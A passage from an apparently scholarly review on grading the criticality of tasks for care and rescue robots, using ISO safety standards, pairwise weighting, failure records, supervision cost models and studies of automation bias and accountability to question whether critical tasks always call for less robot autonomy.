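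Repeated errors also make criticality difficult to grade. If a robot underfills one glass by 20 ml, nobody is worse off. If it underfills every glass, a resident who gets six drinks a day, as in the Lleida study, loses 120 ml a day, or 8% of the study's 1,500 ml target. A careless carer pours too little on some days and too much on others, whereas a badly calibrated robot makes the same error for every resident in the building. Whoever grades "pouring" therefore has to consider all the drinks affected by the same fault.

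Some harm also takes weeks to appear. If the robot misreads a chart and gives a resident slightly too much of a medicine that builds up in the body, the resident might seem well for three weeks and then become confused, which staff may attribute to age. Yanco and Drury set no time limit on "negative effects", so this harm counts in full. Someone who graded the job by watching the robot for an afternoon would miss it. The delay also makes the error worse, because the robot repeats it every day until someone notices.

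These cases suggest grading each subtask in its setting. "Recognising who gets the pills, on a ward where many residents wouldn't notice a mistake" is specific enough to have foreseeable consequences and general enough that a home can list all such subtasks in an afternoon. The grade should cover every repetition of the subtask and any harm that appears later. If a home needs a single grade for a whole job, it should use the highest grade among the subtasks, not the average. The drawback is that nearly every job would then be graded critical, because most jobs include something dangerous. How a high grade should affect the robot's autonomy is a separate question.

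### The risk graph

Engineers who design machine controls already grade at roughly this level of detail. They use ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the parts of a control system that keep people safe. They grade each safety function, which is something the control system does to reduce a particular danger, such as stopping a vehicle when a person is in the way. Designers repeat the assessment for each hazard and each condition of use, according to the guide to the standard by IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

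For every safety function, the designer answers three questions:

- Severity: would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious, meaning normally irreversible or fatal?
- Exposure: are people in the danger zone seldom and briefly, or often or for long? More than once every 15 minutes counts as often.
- Avoidance: could a person get out of the way under some conditions, or scarcely at all?

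The answers determine the required performance level, which is how dependably the safety function has to work. The levels range from a, the least demanding, to e, the most demanding.

| Severity | Exposure | Person can avoid the harm | Person can scarcely avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom and brief | a | b |
| Slight | Often or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom and brief | c | d |
| Serious | Often or long | d | e |

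IFA uses the example of a driverless transport vehicle that must stop when it approaches an obstacle. Its load may weigh tons, so an injury would be serious. People walk freely along its route, so exposure is frequent. It travels at only 3 to 5 km/h, so a pedestrian can generally step aside. Together, these ratings give a required level of d.

The Charité robot is lighter and slower than that, but a knock from a 133 kg machine could break a frail resident's hip, so the potential injury is still serious. Residents use the corridor all day. For the same robot in the same corridor, the level is d again if the person walking there is a nurse, who can step aside, but e if it is a resident with a walking frame, who may not be able to. The hospital robot that carries infusions has a top speed of 7.2 km/h, well above the speed at which IFA assumes people can step aside.

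The 2023 edition of the standard gives designers more guidance on judging whether harm can be avoided. They now consider five factors, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the insurers' association. Three of these can each make harm "scarcely" avoidable on their own: how fast the danger arises, whether there is room to escape, and whether a person can perceive the danger. The other two, unskilled users and complicated operation, count only in combination with other unfavourable factors. Designers also now assume by default that the hazardous event will happen, but may lower the level by one step if they can justify and document a low probability. The default assumption brings the method closer to Yanco and Drury's definition, although the result still measures risk and not criticality alone because it also depends on exposure and avoidance.

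Trained people can still disagree about the result. On a newspaper printing press, IFA assigns level d both to the function that halts the cylinders when someone opens the guard door and to the one that limits their speed while it is open. A third function allows movement only while the operator holds a button down. IFA gives it level c, because the first two have already made the cylinders slow enough to avoid. The official standard for these presses requires level d for the third function, but IFA thinks the standard didn't account for the other two.

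The graph works much less well for medicines. A wrong pill can kill, so severity is serious. Exposure counts as seldom because three medicine rounds a day is far less than once every 15 minutes, and the resident can scarcely avoid the harm. The result is level d, the same as for the transport vehicle and one step below a collision with a frail resident. Hardly anyone would accept that ranking. The 15-minute limit makes sense for workers who reach into a press, but a care home has no reason to apply it to pills.

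### Comparing harms in pairs

The Analytic Hierarchy Process, developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, can handle any kinds of harm that an expert can compare. The expert considers two at a time and rates how much more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 to 9. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, apply it in a system that switches control between an operator and a robot. They too call criticality highly subjective, and use the process to give the experts' judgement some structure. Their experts rank information by its effect on how well the human and robot perform together, which is broader than harm.

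Suppose a senior nurse judges injury 5 times as important as damage and 9 times as important as delay, and damage 3 times as important as delay. Her answers fill a table in which each row compares one harm with the others.

| | Injury | Damage | Delay | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1 | 5 | 9 | 3.56 | 0.75 |
| Damage | 1/5 | 1 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Delay | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

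To get the weights, she multiplies the three numbers in each row, takes the cube root, and divides it by the sum of the three cube roots, which is 4.73. For injury, 1 × 5 × 9 is 45 and the cube root is 3.56, so the weight is 3.56 divided by 4.73, or 0.75.

Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If injury is 5 times as important as damage, and damage 3 times as important as delay, then injury should be 15 times as important as delay, but she said 9. The method measures this inconsistency with a consistency ratio. Hers is about 0.025, and users of the method normally accept anything below 0.10. A colleague who rates injury only 3 times as important as damage, and otherwise agrees with her, gets weights of 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08 and a ratio of zero. His ratio shows that his three answers are consistent with one another, but not that they are right.

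The home can then score each subtask from 0 to 10 on every harm, multiply each score by its weight and add the results. This method can wrongly rank damage and delay above an injury. A subtask that might break a lot of crockery and delay everyone's lunch, without hurting anybody, could score 10 for damage and 10 for delay, for a total of 2.5. One that might injure a resident, with an injury score of 3 and 0 for everything else, gets 2.25. A home can avoid this by putting every subtask that could seriously hurt someone in the top grade and using the weights only to rank the rest, which is close to Yanco and Drury's test of whether a failure affects a life.

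### What failure records measure

Both methods rely on people imagining what might go wrong, a limitation that records of real failures might avoid. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, collected data on 15 robots of seven models over three years. On average a robot ran for 24 hours between failures and was available 54% of the time. The control system caused 32% of the failures, more than any other part. The times varied so widely that the researchers warned against using the averages to predict future failures.

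The log contained 171 failures, with impact measured by downtime, or how long the robot was out of use. Beer and colleagues recount that the overall impact fell over the three years, probably because operators and technicians learned to recognise common faults and ordered troublesome parts in advance. They doubt that downtime properly measures criticality for every type of error.

The fall in impact is a reason for doubt, because a spare motor on the shelf shortens the downtime without changing what the failure could do to a person. If a care robot's wheel breaks and the part takes a week to arrive, the log records a very serious failure, even though carers took the drinks round themselves. It records no downtime when the robot gives a resident the wrong pills and drives on to the next room.

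Other measures based on the robot's work have the same weakness. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, also considered whether a failure suspended the robot's task until someone repaired it, and in one earlier study 94% of failures did. But a pill robot that stops when it detects a fault also suspends its task, which is usually the safer outcome.

In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz use reports from about 450 dives by Sentry, an underwater research robot, to grade failures by whether they ended the mission, changed the robot's behaviour or only worsened its condition. This grading includes failures that occurred during successful missions. On one dive, drag from an attached sensor made Sentry stray from its planned lines, but it still surveyed every depth. The grading required some judgement, because the two language models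 that sorted the reports disagreed in 123 of 387 cases, which the researchers settled by hand.

Thierauf and Scheutz deliberately judge severity by the effect on the task rather than by how people perceive the failure. That is reasonable in the deep sea, where there are no bystanders. In a care home, the same rule would count a prompt delivery of the wrong pills as a success until somebody found the mistake. Failure records are good evidence of how often a robot fails. For the records to show harm, a home would also have to record what happened to the resident and check again some weeks later.

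### Standards for robots in homes and care

Robot standards mostly classify machines and places of use rather than household tasks. ISO (2023), the current edition of ISO 13849-1, does not set required performance levels for particular applications. Designers take these from a product standard, if there is one, or work them out themselves.

The relevant product standard for care robots is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covered three kinds of "personal care robots": mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. It classed a robot as a mobile servant whether it brought water or pills. The edition that will replace it, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The new edition extends to commercial use and includes conditions for physical contact between robots and people, but excludes industrial and medical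 applications. A robot that carries water clearly falls within its scope, but one that chooses medicines may count as medical and fall outside it, so a certificate under ISO 13482 would be no evidence that the robot could choose medicines safely.

Factory robots have their own standard, ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. OEM Magazine reports that the revision adds new classes of robot, with safety tests for each. This standard, too, classifies the robot rather than the task it performs.

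Robots that have to balance, such as two-legged humanoids, fall over when they lose power, possibly onto the person they are helping. Much of this work assumes instead that a machine without power stays still, which is why designers usually want a control system to cut the power when it fails. In 2025 ISO was developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

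The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has detailed rules for safety-related software, but DGUV notes that none are specific to software that uses AI. A humanoid that used an AI model to choose pills in a care home would be outside ISO 25785-1, because a care home isn't an industrial site, and perhaps outside ISO 13482, because choosing pills is medical work.

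## The argument for giving robots less autonomy in critical tasks

A care home that has graded choosing pills as highly critical still has to decide what the grade means for the robot. The usual answer is that the robot should do less of the job on its own. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Errors in a critical task do grave harm.
2. Robots make errors.
3. A human who controls the robot or watches it will prevent or catch enough of those errors.
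4. Critical tasks therefore call for less robot autonomy.

The first premise is true by definition, because criticality is the harm an error would do. The second is also safe to assume. Beer and colleagues expect no robot to be completely reliable, because designers can't write software for every situation that might arise in a home or a hospital.

The third premise is a claim about people, and it could be false. To remove "enough" harm, the human has to remove more than they add through their own mistakes, and the difference has to be worth the hours they spend on it. Controlling a robot is also a different job from watching it. A nurse who must approve each pill before the robot opens the cupboard takes part in every choice, while a nurse who watches a screen as the robot fills forty cups takes part only if she spots something wrong. The second arrangement is level 9 in LORA, one step below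 full autonomy, so a supplier who offers "human oversight" isn't necessarily offering less autonomy.

### Where the argument comes from

Automation researchers were treating severe consequences as a reason for caution before care homes had robots to worry about. In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave designers two sets of criteria for choosing a level of automation. The primary criteria concern the person who works with the machine:

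- Mental workload: whether the automation leaves the nurse with less to do or more.
- Situation awareness: whether she still knows what is going on, such as which residents have had their morning dose.
- Complacency: whether she stops checking because the machine is usually right.
- Skill degradation: whether she could still do the medicine round herself after a year of not doing it.

The secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is, how much harm its decisions and actions could do, and how easily it fits in with the rest of the system. A designer uses the primary criteria to choose a provisional level of automation and the secondary criteria to revise it. Criticality therefore enters at the second step, as a reason to change a level that already suits the person. A designer who starts from criticality, and gives the nurse every decision because pills are dangerous, may leave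 the nurse too busy to decide well.

Caution is greatest where the machine makes decisions. Beer and colleagues, summarising this literature, write that giving a machine high autonomy over a decision may be risky if the outcome could kill or injure somebody. They also repeat a rule from the 2000 paper that for critical tasks the "burden of proof should be on the designer" to show that the system won't hinder the human's performance. In principle, a designer could meet that burden with a highly autonomous robot, as long as the nurse could still do her part.

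The US aviation regulator is stricter. FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of its human factors design standard, tells designers to automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing human involvement or situation awareness. The rule makes more sense as a warning about side effects than as a strict ban. The chapter lists distraction, extra workload, boredom and complacency among these effects. Taken literally, the rule would forbid a robot that brings water, since a nurse who no longer carries the glass is less involved.

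Beer, Fisk and Rogers brought the argument into robotics with the first of their five guidelines, which starts from the task. For work such as healthcare, they advise designers to choose carefully which tasks a robot performs autonomously, and to build the robot so that the people accountable for it can easily diagnose an error and limit the damage. The robot's design matters as much as the choice of tasks, because a nurse who makes every decision but can't tell what the robot has misread will struggle to correct the error.

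### Two thought experiments

Beer, Fisk and Rogers applied their framework to two hypothetical cases. These show how much weight the framework gives to criticality, though they are not evidence about real robots.

The first case is medication. An error could be lethal and a professional would have to answer for it, yet the robot gets a middle level of autonomy, well above manual work. The care home might grade the task as highly critical, divide it into sensing, planning and acting, and test how well the robot does each part. Suppose the robot never forgets a dose and reads printed labels well, but does badly with handwritten changes to the chart. The home then lets it read, remind and carry, and has the nurse choose from the medicines it proposes, which is decision support, level 5. Finally, the home checks how this affects the nurse. If she always approves whatever is first on the list,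 the home has to reconsider the arrangement.

The task here is too critical for the highest level of autonomy, where the robot chooses alone. The robot gets more than the lowest level because of its ability, not the task's criticality. It can do some parts of the job at least as well as a tired person. A robot that couldn't read labels would get less autonomy for the same pills.

The second case is search and rescue. Survivors' lives depend on the robot's work, so the designer starts at teleoperation. This causes a problem under the fifth guideline, which covers how the level of autonomy affects people. An operator who drives by camera sees a narrow strip of rubble and has to remember every turn. They soon become disoriented and can't say which rooms the robot has searched. The designer therefore raises the level of autonomy. The robot might steer round obstacles itself, or drive to a point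 that the operator marks on a map, which leaves the operator free to search the video for signs of survivors, such as a hand or a shoe.

The task is just as critical after the revision. The robot's level of autonomy went up because the operator did the critical part badly when they had full control. Starting with teleoperation still seems sensible, but that supports the argument only as a rule for choosing a first guess, which designers should abandon once they learn how the operator copes.

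### Evidence that people check more when more is at stake

The third premise has some support. Beer and colleagues describe a flight simulation by Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell (2001) in which trained aircrew detected and corrected automation errors more often in critical functions, such as altitude capture (when the autopilot levels the aircraft off at a chosen height), than in less critical ones, such as communications. If nurses behave like these aircrew, they will check the heart medicine more carefully than the vitamin tablets.

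This result suggests where crews directed their attention, but it only compares one function with another. A crew could catch more errors in altitude than in communications and still miss many of both. Attention is also limited. A pilot can neglect the radio for a moment to watch the altitude, but a nurse on a medicine round can safely neglect very little, because almost every cup contains a dangerous item.

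In a simpler experiment, Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) directly varied the scoring penalty for errors. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 and sixteen aged 65 to 74 saw circles flash on a screen. An imperfect decision aid then estimated how many there had been, and participants could accept the estimate or do the counting themselves. As the penalty increased, people accepted the aid's estimate less often, and the younger group adjusted more than the older one. Overall, participants would have scored higher if they had relied on the aid more.

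Ezer and colleagues measured how willing people are to check, which is necessary for catching errors but doesn't guarantee it. Their participants also knew the penalty for a mistake because it was part of the game, whereas a nurse who glances at a small white tablet may not know that mixing it up would be dangerous. The researchers suggested that designers consider stating the risks of relying on an aid explicitly. A care home could do this by having the robot's screen mark the medicines that are most dangerous to mix up. Having to justify their performance also seems to make people more vigilant.

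An automated aid can weaken the checking it depends on. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only their instruments. Both groups had the same kind of task, but the aid made its users respond less often to events that called for a response. Because the volunteers were students in a basic simulator, the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals.

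### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person who only monitors a machine tends to lose track of what it is doing and, over time, to lose the skill to do the job by hand. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It does little harm while the machine works, but when the machine fails, the person has to work out what is going on before they can act.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the problem with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, helped people decide. When the system broke down, people who had depended on it heavily took longer to decide and had been less aware of the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. In a simulated control task, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that automation helped people most when it carried out actions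 for them, but only while it worked. After it failed, people who had been relieved of those actions recovered less well. Beer and colleagues conclude from these two studies that when highly automated systems fail, performance plummets and people need longer to recover.

Recovery time matters most when harm comes quickly. A nurse who needs thirty seconds to realise that the robot has taken pills to the wrong room may be too late to help.

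These studies count against only part of the third premise. They show that a human who only monitors a machine is a poor safeguard, which is a reason to give the human some of the work and, in that sense, to give the machine less autonomy. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) similarly calls it problematic to turn pilots and other operators from active controllers into passive monitors, particularly when society still holds them responsible for what the system does. It also cites earlier evidence that operators can't simply forget about a task that a machine has completely taken over.

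The argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. If the home wants a nurse to catch the robot's errors, it should have her choose the pills with the robot, not just watch it choose. This narrower argument is plausible but has two difficulties.

Sharing a task with a robot doesn't reliably keep a person informed. Beer and colleagues cite an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2001) in which people performed worst after failures at an intermediate level of automation, which left out diagnostic information that the low and high levels provided. A middle level of autonomy can therefore be worse than either a lower or a higher one if the designer doesn't show the person what the robot has read.

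The other difficulty is that operators sometimes use their control wrongly. At a robot rescue competition that Scholtz and colleagues observed in 2004, a robot refused to drive through an opening, apparently because it had detected an obstacle. The operator saw nothing there, switched to manual control and forced the robot through, breaking a sheet of Plexiglas that covered the opening. At the same competition, another robot ran into several obstacles while its operator assumed that its sensors would detect them. A rule that gave operators more control would probably have helped the second operator, who trusted the robot too much, but the first trusted the robot too little and already had plenty of control.

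The laboratory findings also may not fully apply to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of how people process information may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they call the gap between prediction and practice frustrating. An experienced nurse may notice that a resident looks drowsy, or remember that the doctor stopped a medicine last week, while a participant in an experiment has no such information. But she also has to answer the telephone and care for twenty other residents, so it is hard to guess whether she would do better or worse than the participants.

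### Sixteen search missions

Few researchers have tested the third premise by taking away the operator's control of real robots. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) did so in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, using search missions based on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency. Teams of robots had to find objects such as ropes, drills, backpacks and mannequins that stood in for survivors.

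The paper's title mentions 16 missions, but only 12 compare the two conditions. The other four were one-hour cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards. Operators drove the robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total in these runs, which made the researchers wonder how much the operators were needed.

For the comparison, two expert operators each ran three pairs of half-hour missions on a test site in Brisbane. The team had three or four robots, some on tracks and some on legs. In the first mission of each pair, the operator could take control or redirect the robots at any time. In the second, on the same course, the robots explored by themselves. Each course held 16 objects, for a total of 96 in each condition.

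| | With an operator | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety-related emergency stops | 2 | 3 |

The operators improved the score, but mostly in one pair of missions. The lists of finds for each mission add up to 79 for the robots alone, and the total of 81 seems to include two that the operator confirmed after time had run out. Of the 11 objects that separate the operators' 90 from the robots' 79, seven come from a single pair, in which the operator's team found 14 and the robots alone found 7. Someone had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap. The robots alone got little further, and an operator remarked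 that they had needed someone to drive one just past a chair so that it would start planning again. In three of the other five pairs, both conditions found the same number of objects within the time.

Robinson and colleagues calculate a 34% lower rate of emergency stops with an operator, but that is a difference between two stops and three, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

Human control also had drawbacks. Operators rated their mental demand and effort as significantly higher when they could intervene. They also took longer to look at each detection and much longer to report it, probably because they were busy directing robots. The order of the missions may explain part of the difference, since operators always had control in the first run and had therefore seen the course and most of the objects by the time they reviewed the second. In a real disaster, rescuers would learn minutes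 later that a robot had found a survivor.

The operators also used their control less than the phrase "less autonomy" suggests. The robots spent about 70% of the time in a mode where they worked by themselves but the operator could assign tasks or mark areas for them to search first. On average, the operator drove by hand for about two minutes per mission. One operator said a bad mood had made him want to step in more often, though he thought the course might also have been harder. He and his colleague recalled other runs, including one in which operators who didn't trust the autonomy took over, rolled the robots and damaged them. Earlier research that Robinson and colleagues cite found that human operators contribute to more than half of robot failures.

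People still supervised the robots a good deal in the condition without an operator. The robots' detectors gave so many false alarms that the operator had to confirm every find in both conditions. A safety observer also followed each robot and could stop it if it was about to damage something or hurt someone. One operator said he left worrying about safety to the observers. The study therefore measures what an expert adds by directing the search while other people prevent the worst accidents. It had only two operators, who had run about a hundred missions each, so it provides little evidence of what a novice would add.

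After watching the robots work alone, the operators had a higher opinion of them and said they would intervene less in future. That seems right for the open parts of the course but wrong for the narrow gap. Missing a survivor would be equally bad in either place, but the two places differed in how likely the robots were to fail and whether the operator could do anything about it.

### When supervision pays

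A small model makes it easier to see how these quantities fit together. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a robot fills a cup of pills and a nurse may or may not supervise it. Five quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that the robot makes an error with the cup.
- *d* is the share of those errors that the nurse catches in time.
- *h* is the probability that supervision itself causes an error, for example because the nurse overrules a correct choice.
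- *c* is the cost of supervising one cup.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.

Without supervision, the expected loss per cup is *pL*. With supervision, the nurse misses a share 1 − *d* of the robot's errors and adds some of her own, so the expected loss is *c* + (*p*(1 − *d*) + *h*)*L*. Supervision pays when the second amount is smaller than the first. Subtracting the common terms leaves *c* < (*pd* − *h*)*L*, or:

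*L* > *c* / (*pd* − *h*), provided that *pd* is greater than *h*.

The condition at the end means that the nurse must prevent more errors than she causes. Suppose a robot errs once in a hundred cups (*p* = 0.01), and a nurse catches 60% of its errors (*d* = 0.6), causes one error in a thousand cups (*h* = 0.001) and costs 0.50 euros per cup, or about a minute of her time. Then *pd* − *h* is 0.006 − 0.001 = 0.005, and the threshold is 0.50 / 0.005 = 100 euros. The traditional argument works under these conditions, because supervision isn't worth it for spilled water but clearly is for heart medicine.

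Now suppose the manufacturer improves the robot until it errs once in a thousand cups (*p* = 0.001). The nurse rarely sees a mistake, so she stops looking closely and catches only 10% of the robot's errors (*d* = 0.1). She now prevents 0.0001 errors per cup but still causes 0.001, so supervision does harm whatever the value of *L*.

| Loss from an uncaught error (euros) | First robot, alone | First robot, supervised | Improved robot, alone | Improved robot, supervised |
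|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 100.00 | 50.50 | 10.00 | 19.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000.00 | 5,000.50 | 1,000.00 | 1,900.50 |

In the last two columns, supervision does more damage as the task becomes more critical, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Either change alone would have caused this failure. If the robot improves and the nurse stays as alert as before, she prevents 0.0006 errors per cup but still causes 0.001. If the robot stays the same and she becomes less alert, she prevents as many errors as she causes, so the home pays for her time without reducing errors.

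Some of the things the model leaves out favour supervision. It treats every error as separate, but a nurse who catches a repeated fault once can stop the rest. The share she catches may also rise with *L*, if nurses respond to high stakes as the aircrew did. Other omissions count against supervision. The model assumes that *d* is the same at any time of day, which is unrealistic for night shifts, and it treats the nurse's errors as being as harmful as the robot's.

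### Why criticality alone can't fix the level

As the loss from an error grows, the cost of the nurse's time becomes negligible, and the choice between arrangements depends only on their error rates. High criticality is then a good reason to spend money on preventing errors, but it does not determine which arrangement produces the fewest.

The home's third option is to have the nurse do the whole job. With the first robot, the home can expect 10 errors per thousand cups if the robot works alone and 5 if it has a supervisor. If a nurse working alone makes 3, the home should not use the robot. If she is so overworked that she makes 20, the supervised robot is the best choice. The improved robot makes only 1 error working alone, which is fewer than the nurse makes in either case. The best level of autonomy therefore ranges from none to full, even though the pills are equally dangerous each time.

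The strongest reason for starting with low autonomy may be that nobody knows a new robot's error rate. To be 95% confident that the robot makes a mistake in fewer than one in a thousand of the cups it fills, the home needs it to fill about 3,000 in a row without an error. With 40 residents and three rounds a day, that takes 25 days, during which a nurse has to check every cup thoroughly. Showing an error rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 error-free cups, or nearly seven years. Both figures assume that conditions stay the same, so a software update or a new supplier of tablets could invalidate the earlier results.

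This is a reasonable argument for caution in a task where one error can kill, and it fits the rule that the designer carries the burden of proof. But it depends as much on how little is known about the robot as on the danger of the task, so it weakens as the robot's record grows. It also assumes that the nurse's checks during the trial are good, which the home shouldn't take for granted. The home can test them by having a pharmacist put the wrong tablet in a few cups, counting how many the nurse catches, and removing any missed ones before the cups leave the medicine room.

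## Accountability for what the robot does

Accountability means having to answer for an outcome and justify one's conduct. For example, a nurse who checks the pills a robot provides may have to explain herself if she misses an error. Accountability is easy to confuse with causing the outcome, deserving blame for it, or having to pay for it.

A medication error on a hospital ward can result from decisions by the robot's maker, the nurse and the hospital. For example, a doctor stops a patient's blood thinner and records the change in a handwritten note on the chart. The maker trained the robot's software mostly on printed text, so the robot misses the note and proposes the drug as before. The nurse, who has twenty minutes to approve forty cups of medication, presses "yes", and the patient has a serious bleed. The hospital chose the robot, kept the handwritten charts and set the nurse's time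 limit.

| | Helped cause the bleed | Deserves blame | Has to answer for it | May have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes, by approving the pill | Perhaps, if she had time to read the note | Yes, to her manager and her professional regulator | Possibly, though her employer usually pays |
| Hospital | Yes, by how it set up the work | Perhaps, if it knew the robot misread handwriting | Yes, to the patient and to inspectors | Yes, if it was careless |
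| Maker | Yes, by how it trained the software | Perhaps, if it never tested handwriting | Yes, to the hospital and to regulators | Yes, if the robot was defective, even if the maker took care |
| Robot | Yes, by missing the note | No | No | No, because it owns nothing |

A ward manager who was on holiday that day did nothing to cause the bleed and may deserve no blame, but she still has to account for how her ward gives out medicines. The nurse helped cause the bleed but may be blameless if the robot's screen showed "chart checked".

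The robot's log might show that its software detected some handwriting and ignored it. That is useful evidence, but a person has to explain why the hospital bought a robot that ignores handwriting when so many of its charts are handwritten.

### Why a human has to answer

Beer and colleagues expected that as robots came to seem more like teammates, people might see accountability as split between the human and the robot. They argued that a robot can't be accountable for detecting its own errors, and that a human must take that responsibility.

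Robots can detect some of their own errors. The pill robot could weigh each cup or compare a tablet's barcode with the chart. The claim is about who answers when such a check fails or doesn't exist, and read that way it is hard to dispute. But it shows only that some human must answer, who need not be the person standing closest. The engineer who decided what the robot would check seems at least as answerable for the missed note as the nurse. Beer and colleagues expected accountability in healthcare to fall on professionals and staff, and they cite research in which such staff worried about robot errors and who would answer for them.

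If the nurse is to answer for the robot's errors, she needs the authority to refuse a pill without asking anyone's permission. She needs the original chart, not the robot's transcript of it, so that her information doesn't come only from the robot. She also needs time. Forty cups in twenty minutes leaves her thirty seconds per cup to read the chart and identify every tablet.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts unless a person objects. Although the operators were formally in charge, it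 is hard to see how they could have used the ten seconds well.

### Whether accountability makes people check

Holding a supervisor accountable is only useful if it changes what she does. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from a flight simulation in which an automated aid reports events and recommends responses, while the participant's own instruments show what is really happening. Participants make an omission error when they miss an event that the aid failed to report, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation.

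Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, shows how common both errors are when people don't have to justify what they do. In the experiment with 80 students described earlier, those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, against 0.18 for those without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, although they knew that the instruments were always right. They even underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 81 or 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time.

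The students with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it, because the aid helped with the many ordinary events. A hospital's average error rate could therefore fall after it buys a robot, even as its nurses get worse at catching the robot's errors.

Requiring a second person to sign off may not reduce errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, two-person crews made omission and commission errors about as often as people working alone. Training about the problem reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task with a group, and they may come to see a computer as another member of the group.

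Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in 2000. They told one group of participants that nobody would evaluate their performance, and told four other groups that they would be evaluated and would have to justify their performance. According to Beer and colleagues, the accountable participants made fewer omission and commission errors. Errors fell when people had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, so it matters what the manager asks about. For example, a nurse who has to account for how quickly she finishes the round has no extra reason to look at the tablets.

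A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors unless they were accountable for their performance.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed airline-style accountability demands on pilots in simulated flights with computerised cockpits, and the demands made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.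 Still, the study suggests that a hospital would gain little by writing accountability into experienced nurses' job descriptions. These nurses probably feel accountable already, so the concern is whether working with the robot weakens that feeling.

### Who people blame when the robot seems to decide

*Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) reports an experiment in which people assembled Lego models with help from a robot. When the robot seemed more autonomous, people blamed it more for errors and themselves less, and they also gave it more of the credit. When the robot explained what it was doing, people blamed the other participants less but didn't blame the robot any less.

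That last result fits a field observation from a hospital, cited by Hsiung, León and colleagues (2023) in *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event*. When a delivery robot did something inexplicable, the nurses who worked around it blamed co-workers for having disturbed it. They might not have done so if the robot had explained its behavior.

In Hsiung and colleagues' experiment, 55 people balanced and carried a weighted box with a human partner, not a robot, and then learned that they had done badly. The researchers expected participants to blame the partner, but those who had experienced nothing unusual tended to blame themselves, while those who had experienced a surprising event spread the blame over themselves, the partner and the event. If people react to robots in the same way, a robot that often does surprising things could leave everyone on a ward feeling only slightly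 responsible, though a study of people carrying a box together is weak evidence for this.

People's beliefs about the division of work may matter as much as the division itself. NC State University describes an experiment by Douglas Gillan, Caleb Furlough and Thomas Stokes in which participants usually blamed the robot for an error if they had read that it was autonomous and that the human was only monitoring it. Gillan asks whether employers will want efficient robots that make it harder to hold their staff to account. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) reports a study in which a humanoid robot called Robovie, controlled by a researcher in another room, miscounted participants' scores in a scavenger hunt and so denied them a $20 prize. Most of the participants argued with the robot, and 65% said that it was at least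 partly to blame.

Some readers take a study of factory robots as further evidence that people hand over responsibility. In *How automation level influences moral decisions of humans collaborating with industrial robots*, Eich, Klichowicz and Bocklisch (2023) gave 222 people eight stories in which a robot malfunctions, four about death and four about injury. In one story, the robot is heading for five colleagues at a deadly speed, and the participant can save them only by pushing a heavier colleague into its path. Within each set of four, the human and the robot work more closely together from one story to the next, from separate tasks in separate zones to holding the same component.

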